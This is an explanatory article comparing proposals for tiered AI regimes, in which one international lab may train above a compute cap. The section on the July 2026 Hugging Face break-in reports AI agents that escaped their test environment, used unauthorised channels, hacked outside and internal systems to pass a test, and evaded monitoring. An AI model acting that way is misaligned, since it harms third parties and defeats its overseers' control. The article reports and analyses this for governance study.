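# Tiered AI regimes: one international frontier lab above a cap, national and private developers below it

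## What a tiered regime is and what it is meant to achieve

A tiered AI regime allows only one international lab to develop artificial intelligence above a set level, called the cap. Several governments found and oversee this joint lab together. National laboratories and private companies, the capped developers, may continue to build models, sell them and compete with one another, as long as their models stay below the cap.

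No such body exists as of December 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states only in November to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that 29 countries signed a treaty for that organization in July, and *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) announced a European lab on 2 December. Neither the organization nor the lab has any exclusive rights.

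Tiered regimes have been proposed in a small number of draft treaties and policy papers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that some set one threshold, while others add a higher one above which only a central international institution may develop AI. In the two-threshold designs, national and private developers may work between the thresholds, but must report, accept inspection or hold a licence. A few authors also propose a still higher limit that even the international institution may not exceed.

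Several other designs resemble a tiered regime. Under a total ban, nobody may train above the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a ban that lets people keep using existing models, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a halt until developers can safely build AI far beyond human ability. A complete monopoly would move all AI development into the international body, including the modest systems that a tiered regime leaves to the market. Licensing lets several developers into the top tier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a scheme in which any company that submits to oversight may train the riskiest models. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is harder to classify. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026),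 the company wants the same limits for all developers and would let those limits change as safeguards improve. The proposal would therefore set a cap but, unlike a tiered regime, give no single body a standing right to exceed it.

### Weights, compute and training

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. To find the weights, the developer starts from random values, has the model guess the next word of a text, compares the guess with the real word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a trained model. Finding the weights takes an enormous amount of computation, but copying them takes almost none, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. *Increased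 Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the resulting spread as irreversible.

Each of those small shifts requires arithmetic. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP spent on producing it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten thousand of them nearly twelve days at that rate. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at their peak.

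Governments already use training-compute thresholds, though to trigger obligations rather than to cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that this brings duties such as risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposals for international agreements often include both a cap and a lower threshold above which training is supervised. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, not all of them tiered. Three of them set both thresholds, and all three put the supervision threshold at a hundredth of the cap. In a tiered regime with the same spacing, companies would work under inspection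 across a hundredfold range of training compute, and their most capable legal models would come from that range.

After a model learns to predict text, the developer trains it further in a phase called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers or finished tasks. Post-training changes the same weights again, usually in ways that make the model more useful. Once the model is in service, it uses inference compute, the computation needed to answer or act. The amount can be varied. A user with spare chips can generate a hundred answers to a hard problem and keep the best one. The gains from doing so are large enough that *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes them when calculating how to train a model.

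Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the first phase of training or also post-training and inference. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that training has recently used nearly 70 per cent of AI data-centre capacity, and expects the balance to shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. The figure is rough, but if that shift happens, a cap on training alone would leave a growing share of the world's AI computation uncapped.

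Scaling laws are the basis for counting the arithmetic used to train a model, even though the danger lies in what the model can do. Researchers found these regularities by training many models of different sizes. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls along a power law as the model and its training data grow, so each increase by the same factor lowers the loss by the same proportion. Since larger models and more data both take more compute, a developer can forecast with some confidence how much ten times the compute will lower the loss. Developers have acted on these forecasts by training with more compute. Training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

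A cap in FLOP limits a model's performance fairly well, but it limits capabilities, which are what worry governments, less reliably. Pilz and colleagues define performance as a hard measurement such as loss, and capabilities as the problems that a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

### The ceiling and the gap

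People who propose tiered regimes tend to conflate two goals. One is an absolute ceiling, meaning that capped developers never reach a given dangerous capability, regardless of what the joint lab does. The other is a relative gap, meaning that the joint lab is always more capable than they are by a margin large enough to matter.

Proposals differ in emphasis. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, focus mostly on the cap. Their joint lab would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop building if it failed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts more weight on the joint project's lead over its rivals. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people do. The project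 would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it was decisively ahead and could slow down at dangerous moments. If a rival kept doubling its training compute every six months, it would take about twenty months to close a tenfold gap and less than ten to close a threefold one.

An example with invented figures shows how a regime can meet one goal but not the other. Suppose that the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the joint lab trains at 10²⁷, and a model trained with current methods needs 10²⁶ FLOP before it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. At the start the regime meets both goals, because capped developers are limited to a tenth of the compute needed for the pathogen capability and the joint lab has a hundred times their compute.

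Some years later, researchers everywhere have learned to get the same result from a tenth of the compute. A legal run of 10²⁵ FLOP now achieves what used to take 10²⁶, so any capped developer that can pay for the run can obtain the pathogen capability. The joint lab has the better methods too, so its 10²⁷ FLOP now achieve what used to take 10²⁸, and it still has a hundred times the effective compute of a capped developer. The lab has kept its relative lead, but the cap no longer holds other developers below a fixed level of capability, even though nobody broke a rule.

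Conversely, the ceiling can hold while the gap falls to zero. Suppose the member states see the change coming and cut the cap to 10²⁴ FLOP, so that capped developers stay where they were, safely short of the pathogen capability. Suppose also that the joint lab cannot show its large models to be safe, so it shuts them down and works only with a model about as capable as those outside the lab.

Pilz and colleagues write the performance of a model as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f stands for the efficiency of current methods. If C is the cap, J is the compute used in the joint lab's largest run, and D is the performance at which the danger begins, then the ceiling holds while f(C) is less than D, and the gap between the two tiers is f(J) − f(C). Better methods raise f for every budget, so with C fixed, f(C) rises toward D. The gap need not shrink, since f(J) rises as well.

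Pilz and colleagues give these movements names. The access effect is the fall over time in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and the performance effect is the rise in the performance that a given sum buys. Large investors can therefore stay ahead while capabilities that only they once had spread to everyone behind them. The model is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about how steep the curves are. They also measure investment in money, whereas a cap would usually be set in FLOP. This matters because cheaper chips let more developers reach the cap but not exceed it, while better methods change what a run at the cap can produce.

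Even the gap is less secure than the notation suggests. Some tasks have a maximum level of performance, and once the leader reaches it, others can catch up. In the same paper's example, programs that read handwritten digits have scored above 99 per cent since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing. It is unknown whether the capabilities that matter to a joint lab have such a maximum. If they do, the lab's lead will shrink as capped developers approach the same level.

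How much it matters if the ceiling fails but the joint lab keeps its lead depends on the harm in question. In computer security the lead may be enough, because the joint lab's stronger models could find holes in software, and engineers could close them, before weaker models elsewhere could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may greatly favour the attacker, so that even much better models would not protect the victims of an engineered disease. Governments that adopt a tiered regime out of fear of pandemics therefore cannot rely on the joint lab's lead once the ceiling has gone. The ceiling also seems to matter more than the lead if the fear is that a model will escape human control, because each additional developer able to build such a model adds another chance of an accident.

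The cap could apply only to certain capabilities. Proposals for international projects generally put all development of the most capable models inside the project, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). One note in that series instead suggests limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. This may not be technically feasible, as the note acknowledges. It would make the regime easier for industry to accept, but inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous capabilities from useful ones within the same model, which they cannot do by counting FLOP.

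The design therefore depends on two questions. The first is how states set the cap and adjust it when better methods change what it permits. The second is whether the tiers stay apart, since capped developers might catch up through better algorithms, leaks from the joint lab or hidden chips, and any member state might leave. The two questions need separate answers. Even if member states revised the cap with perfect judgement, they would lose both the ceiling and the gap if a thief copied the joint lab's weights. The joint lab might regain its lead by training a better model, but the ceiling would be lost permanently.

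## The main proposals and what each tier may do

Published proposals set caps from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP, except for one that gives no number. The rules above and below a cap matter as much as the number. For example, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP appears both in a plan to let only one laboratory exceed it and in a plan to stop everyone from doing so.

### A monopoly above the line

Hausenloy and colleagues describe the simplest version. Only MAGIC could train above the cap, and member states would require cloud-computing companies to refuse to host such runs for anyone else. In a footnote, they suggest a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they thought appropriate given the compute that frontier models used in 2023.

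Another footnote divides training below the cap by size. Above a "Frontier Threshold", the developer's own government would monitor training closely, require detailed reports and carry out regular audits. Above a "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. The paper does not link the figure of 10²⁴ to either threshold, but it fits only the Horizon Threshold, since it is the size at which cloud companies would have to refuse a training run. The paper gives no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

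Developers below the cap would keep most of their business. Systems with a single purpose, such as reading medical images or detecting fraud, would stay legal, as would general-purpose models below the Frontier Threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues considered such models, as they stood in 2023, largely controllable because people supervised what they did. They propose lowering the threshold as methods improve.

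Hausenloy and colleagues expect the joint lab's first products also to be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Alphabet's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with the results going to all member states. Powerful general-purpose systems would come later, if at all. For some years, MAGIC might therefore make little use of its exclusive right to work above the cap, and the regime would be much like a ban on such work combined with a shared research institute.

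Any state could join the moratorium. The paper suggests the United States and China as possible champions, together with a first group of supporting countries. Many states would take part, but joining would not give them a place in the laboratory. A small group of vetted scientists would do the advanced work, either at one site in a neutral country such as Singapore or in a network of fewer than ten labs.

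### Limits on the joint lab itself

Tolga Bilge's 2023 draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation sets a fixed upper limit on all training runs, whereas MAGIC has none for its own. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise the draft, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Between those limits, the laboratory would build advanced models and study how to make them safe, including how to get an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend (the alignment problem).

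The top of the band is 250 times the bottom, so the laboratory's largest run could never use more than 250 times the compute of the largest legal run outside it, however well its safety work went. That is still a large lead, but the final ban would fix the maximum lead in advance, whereas MAGIC could keep widening its lead for as long as it showed that its models were safe.

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It has the same three zones but defines them by risk instead of FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, an international joint lab would take over once the risk of a model exceeded a "tolerable" level. Above an "unacceptable" level, all development would stop "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Unlike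 Bilge's upper limit, this one would allow the joint lab to go further once somebody had worked out how to do so safely.

A line based on risk would not go out of date when developers found more efficient methods. But someone would have to estimate a model's risk before it was trained, and honest experts could disagree about which zone a planned model belonged to. With a FLOP limit, they could at least agree on how to calculate whether the model was above it.

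The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a joint laboratory and compute thresholds, but not for a tiered regime. Its signatories ask for international compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a "CERN for AI Safety" (named after the European particle-physics laboratory), a commission to monitor compliance, and access to safe models through APIs, which let people use a model without holding its weights. Their list of core components gives no figures. It presents the laboratory as a place to pool resources and expertise, and does not reserve work above the thresholds for it. States could adopt the whole list and still ban such work for everyone, or license several developers to do it.

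### Approval instead of exclusion

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport first published in 2024, calls its joint lab GUARD. *How to Catch a GPU* takes the plan's thresholds from the April 2025 edition, which sets a prohibition above 10²⁷ FLOP and a licence requirement above 10²⁵. Developers would also need a licence to modify an existing model in ways that made it more capable, regardless of how much compute they used, so the plan also controls post-training.

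It also limits how fast hardware may compute. The prohibition begins at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, and the licence requirement begins at 10¹⁷, about the speed of 100 H100s. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a training run would take 10⁸ seconds, more than three years, to reach the prohibited total of 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 proposal to prevent AGI and superintelligence, has the same two limits on total compute but allows hardware to run ten times faster. A developer could then reach the prohibited total in under four months, which would leave inspectors much less time to notice a violation.

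The line between the tiers is least firm in Forethought's January 2026 note, which calls its joint project "Intelsat for AGI" after the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. The note contains three versions of the central rule. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. A longer table limits the ban to frontier models for AI research and development. In the draft treaty, members may train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves the run and can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research.

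These would be three quite different regimes. Under the treaty text, a company could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP and sell it, as long as the model was not good at AI research. The 10²⁷ figure would then be a reporting threshold, and the actual cap would be on the ability to do AI research. Forethought's choice of that capability makes sense for a project that wants to stay ahead, because a rival whose models could do AI research might use them to overtake it. But if inspectors could not tell whether a very large general-purpose model had that skill, the project would have to reject every such model, which would bring back the ban in the summary.

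Private companies would also work in the upper tier under Forethought's proposal, in which the international project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One company could then be building AGI under contract while its competitors had to ask the same project for permission to train models. MAGIC would instead employ its own scientists in its own facilities.

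The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought counts as essential to the supply of chips. Other states could buy in later, as could companies worth more than a trillion dollars, though companies would have no vote. Forethought encourages China to join on these terms and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

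States that did not join could remain in good standing, and buy access to some of the project's models, if they did not attack members or train above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Members would have the same cap, but non-members would find it much harder to reach, because the draft lists the right to buy H100s or better chips among the benefits of membership. A hundred thousand H100s at peak speed need nearly four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so a non-member without its own chip industry would probably never come near the cap.

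### Where a tiered regime turns into a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that resembles MAGIC but lacks its central exemption. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, which might include information security, forecasts of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much compute it took.

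The treaty also commits states to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency would enforce the ban, adjust the thresholds, and study highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. No article lets it train such systems, and it is hard to see how it could learn to control something that nobody may build. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti's treaty would be a tiered regime if it had one more clause, allowing the agency to train above 10²⁴ FLOP while the ban still applied to everyone else.

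Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti's treaty at 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge's at 10²³ and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. These are the levels at which regulation starts, so the list can mislead readers about where development is prohibited. Miotti's prohibition begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, while Bilge's treaty requires everyone but the joint lab to stop at 10²³.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published the strictest of these texts in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement, to 10²³ FLOP. Companies could therefore keep selling their existing models but could improve them only within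 that lower limit. Miotti's proposal would not allow such sales for models above its threshold, because it bans their possession and use.

New training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under heavy supervision. The developer would have to disclose all its code and data beforehand and use only methods from an official list. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Companies could still compete on price or service in this range, but could hardly do so by inventing a better way to train. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The agreement would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

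The agreement's technical agency may authorise exceptions to the ban for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It oversees these larger runs, and either the United States or China can veto them. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, instead required a two-thirds vote of the agreement's governing council. Both versions grant exceptions for specific activities. A hospital supplier might receive one for a diagnostic model, but no organisation would have MAGIC's standing right to train above the limit.

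The same agency could, in principle, repeatedly authorise a single international laboratory to do safety research above 10²⁴ FLOP. That would come close to a tiered regime without changing the treaty's wording. MIRI does not want this to happen soon and rejects a joint development project for now, arguing that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI. But its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a cautious, globally monitored project. The dispute between MIRI and supporters of a joint lab is therefore partly about whether the lab should work above the cap from the start or only after a ban has held for years, perhaps decades.

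The table compares the designs. The entries for Bilge's treaty and the CIGI convention come from Scholefield and colleagues, and the numbers for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Who may work above the cap | Cap | Reporting threshold | Final ban for all | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 | MAGIC only | 10²⁴ FLOP | "Frontier Threshold", no number | None | Open to all states |
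| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, 2023 | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10²³ FLOP | None listed | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | States that sign |
| CIGI framework convention, 2024 | International joint AI lab | "Tolerable" risk | None listed | "Unacceptable" risk, until controls exist | States that join |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 edition | GUARD | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, licence | None listed | States that join |
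| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | The joint project | Ability to automate AI research | 10²⁷ FLOP, approval | None | Nine founding states; others may buy in |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI, 2023 | Nobody | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Same as the cap | Open to all states |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Nobody, apart from authorised exceptions | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | Same as the cap | Led by the United States and China; open to others |

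### Why the caps differ so widely

Part of the ten-thousandfold spread arises because the proposals were written at different times. Hausenloy and colleagues chose their cap with the frontier models of 2023 in mind. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs grew about 23-fold between October 2023, when the MAGIC paper appeared, and January 2026, when Forethought published its note. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that kept pace would have reached about 2 × 10²⁵, and Forethought's figure is more than forty times that.

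Publication dates also cannot explain why the MIRI and Forethought figures differ by a factor of a thousand, since the two texts came out within three months of each other.

Individual authors have also changed their thresholds. In 2023 Miotti proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and Bilge a monopoly above 10²³. By April 2025 the plan they wrote together set the prohibition at 10²⁷. Growth in training runs over those eighteen months accounts for a factor of about eight. The rest of the increase presumably reflects a change of mind about where the danger begins or what governments might accept. These authors' overlapping work is also a reason not to treat each proposal as independent support for the design.

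Because MIRI wants a halt, its drafters set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than it took to train some existing models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so a developer could not legally train either again. They argue that too high a limit could be catastrophic, and that developers will probably have learned to get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP by the time an agreement takes effect.

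Forethought wants the joint project to have a lead over other developers, and it lists political feasibility first among its criteria. A project that plans to stay ahead by paying for much larger training runs has less need for a low cap on everyone else. A low cap would mainly give more companies and governments a reason to oppose the regime. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would let most developers carry on as they are, which makes the regime easier to accept but leaves far more capable models outside the joint project.

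But not every proposal to stop dangerous AI sets a low limit. Aguirre would prohibit AGI, yet he puts his limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, has a prohibition at 10²⁵ and no lower threshold. The remaining disagreement is about how much compute a dangerous model would take, and the authors have little evidence on that question. MIRI's drafters write that nobody knows, and ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses. Forethought's note describes itself as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

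The same FLOP cap may allow different amounts of training under different proposals, because they count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI agreement converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counts them as they are, whichever gives the higher total. Developers commonly train with 16-bit or shorter numbers because chips process them faster. Miotti's definition, read literally, would exclude most of that arithmetic, so a run far above 10²⁴ FLOP by MIRI's method could be legal under his treaty.

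## Why one body should be allowed above the cap, and why others should be allowed below it

Wherever states put the cap, supporters of a tiered regime have to explain why one laboratory may do what nobody else may. A critic of MAGIC posed a dilemma. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is surely safe, states will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, MAGIC cannot safely exceed it either. The cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory knows no better than a company. The critic added that people may accept a limit that applies to everyone, but they will resent a rule that lets a supposedly more responsible group build what they may not control.

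Risk presumably rises with capability above the cap, whereas the dilemma treats everything above it as equally risky. States unsure where the danger begins would sensibly set the cap somewhat below their best guess, so models just above it would probably, but not certainly, be safe. One lab could explore the range above the cap in small steps. Other states would want to do the same, as the critic predicts, but each additional developer would add to the risk that someone goes too far or has their weights stolen.

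How much the number of developers matters depends on how hard the models are to control. Suppose control is merely difficult, and each developer above the cap has an independent 2 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of a model. The chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, so the critic is badly wrong to claim that it does not matter who builds the model. If control is almost impossible and each has a 90 per cent chance of losing it, the critic is nearly right, because restricting the work to one lab lowers the total only from near certainty to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and ten real developers would add less risk than the calculation implies because they share methods and therefore flaws. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point, that one international institution may be safer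 if every additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks.

### Pace and the freedom to stop

The risk may also depend on how quickly a developer works and whether it is in a position to stop. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial pressure could push the leading labs into a race to the bottom on safety. Hausenloy and colleagues write of a "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. A company that accepts this loss of performance may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a lab with no legal competitors can accept it. Forethought argues that pausing for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems are speeding up AI research.

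The same argument applies to a national lab. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes it for a centralised American project, which could extend its lead and gain time. The lab's freedom to stop depends on its rivals staying below the cap. If China remained outside Forethought's project and kept training, the project would still be in a race.

A lab with the power to stop development may choose to continue. MAGIC's mandate is to halt when it cannot prove its models safe, but Forethought's project is meant to build superintelligence eventually, and its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this faster timeline in return for more control over the process. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes in the project, enough to decide most questions alone, so the pace would depend heavily on how the US government judged the risk.

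Companies can also stop, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. If every developer had to meet the same standards, a cautious one would lose less by waiting. Slowing development is therefore a good reason to regulate the race, but licensing several developers might slow it as effectively as a monopoly would.

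### The Hugging Face break-in

Events in July 2026 give some evidence of whether a developer can contain the models it trains. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, which could take actions as well as answer questions, and OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the test environment, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No human directed any of this.

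OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

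The optimistic reading is that OpenAI had effective safeguards and failed to use them. It ran these tests without the protections around its public products. When it later added the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A joint lab in no hurry could insist on such safeguards for every test. MAGIC would also keep its sensitive systems off the internet, which should have prevented the attack on an outside company, though not necessarily the one on the developer's own network.

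But OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the weeks when the behaviour developed. OpenAI had also tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents found flaws nobody had known about. Its training may have made matters worse by rewarding models that reached their goals by forbidden means. Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

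The problem is not confined to one company. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which it had mistakenly connected models under test to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. These were ordinary human errors. An international lab would make some too, and might be slower to notice them. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May did not reach the leaders who handled the security response in July. MAGIC would divide its scientists into separate compartments to stop secrets leaking, which could also stop warnings from spreading.

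The break-in shows that money and expertise do not guarantee containment, even of models far short of superintelligence. Containment may still be possible, since OpenAI had left out precautions that might well have worked. But the break-in should give states reason to doubt any plan that relies mainly on the joint lab's good intentions.

### Research, shared benefits and inspection

A joint lab might need models above the cap to learn how to control them. The Hugging Face case lends this some support. OpenAI found that forbidden communication between agents became more common as one of its training runs went on, and researchers limited to much weaker models might never have seen it. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also expects the hardest problems to appear only in advanced systems, but treats this as a reason not to build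 them, because humanity might not recover from a failure.

Some developers hope that AI will do much of the safety research, and OpenAI describes automating this work as urgent. MIRI's drafters reply that early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem, while a system strong enough to solve it would be more dangerous to create. This plan works only if some models are both capable enough to help and safe enough to use, and nobody has shown whether such models are possible.

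The need for an exemption also depends on how high the cap is. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, safety researchers could study very capable models without special permission, but under a cap of 10²⁴ they could not train anything like the models that developers already sell. An exemption is therefore most useful when the cap is low, which is also when models just above it are least dangerous. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than a single institution with a monopoly.

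A shared lab could also give states a reason to accept the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that states with no leading AI company would gain influence over the technology and a share of its results, and that sharing a scientific discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. Forethought would go further and reserve a tenth of the project's equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. States do seem to want something like this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that AI "bridge powers" need a joint project to protect their sovereignty, security and economic growth. But this is an argument for a frontier lab, and the same states might decide to build one without accepting a cap. A lab that stayed within the cap could also share scientific tools, so the hope of such benefits does not by itself justify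 the exemption.

The political evidence is mixed. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), by MAGIC co-author Andrea Miotti, urges governments to act before another warning shot. Both pieces fit the critic's view that people find it easier to accept a ban that applies equally to everyone, although a ban on superintelligence could leave room for a joint lab working on weaker systems.

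Inspectors may need to understand frontier AI, and one way to understand it is to build it, as American officials argued about atomic energy in 1946. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators should establish after an incident, including whether the agents deceived people and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take months, and staff who had trained similar models would surely be better at it. But it was the period set by OpenAI that limited the July investigation. And MIRI's inspectors would have an easier task, because they could spot a method missing from the approved list without a frontier laboratory.

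### If nobody can control the models

Some people inside the industry agree with MIRI's drafters that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, at least at the level of superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Hindustan Times that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

If nobody can control any model above the cap, most of the case for the exemption fails. Working slowly would only delay the disaster. Being free to stop would help only if the lab saw the danger in time, and MIRI's drafters argue that developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Security designed to prevent theft would not contain a model that could escape. Researchers would learn little from experiments if nobody could recover from the first serious failure. States could share the benefits of weaker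 systems, and inspectors could train on them, without a lab above the cap.

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models above its cap, so it does not assume that every such model is uncontrollable. A joint lab that stayed within the range of those existing models would take risks that the agreement already partly accepts, although training a new model is riskier than running a familiar one. The sharpest disagreement is over whether the lab could recognise when it had to stop.

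### The case for and against a lower tier

Supporters of a tiered regime have to defend competition below the cap against people who would put all AI development under one body. Forethought lists less innovation and abuse of power among the dangers of centralising AI. OpenAI argues that competition encourages innovation, gives users more choice and helps keep power from gathering in one organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but its points about innovation and choice can be judged on their merits. Many useful products do not need a frontier model, and one international body is unlikely to think of them all or serve every market well.

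Power is harder to disperse in this way. Companies below the cap could limit the joint lab's control over everyday products, but they could not check a lab whose models were far better than theirs. The larger the gap between the tiers, the less the lower tier protects against misuse of the upper one. That protection has to come from how the lab itself is set up. For example, Forethought's plan would give all founding governments access to switches that shut down the lab's data centres.

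The strongest argument for allowing others to develop AI below the cap may be that governments are more likely to agree to it. A government that asks its companies to stay below a cap takes away some of their future products. Under a full monopoly it would have to take away their whole AI business, and many governments would refuse to join. Hausenloy and colleagues do not examine whether states would accept even MAGIC's milder terms.

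The drawback of this consent is that capped developers keep the staff, chips and organisations that a state could use to start a forbidden project. MIRI's drafters acknowledge the same weakness in their ban. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, but could move much faster with the chips it already has (a later section covers this breakout time). They keep the chips anyway so that people can go on using existing AI. The danger from hardware is therefore an objection to any regime that leaves data centres running.

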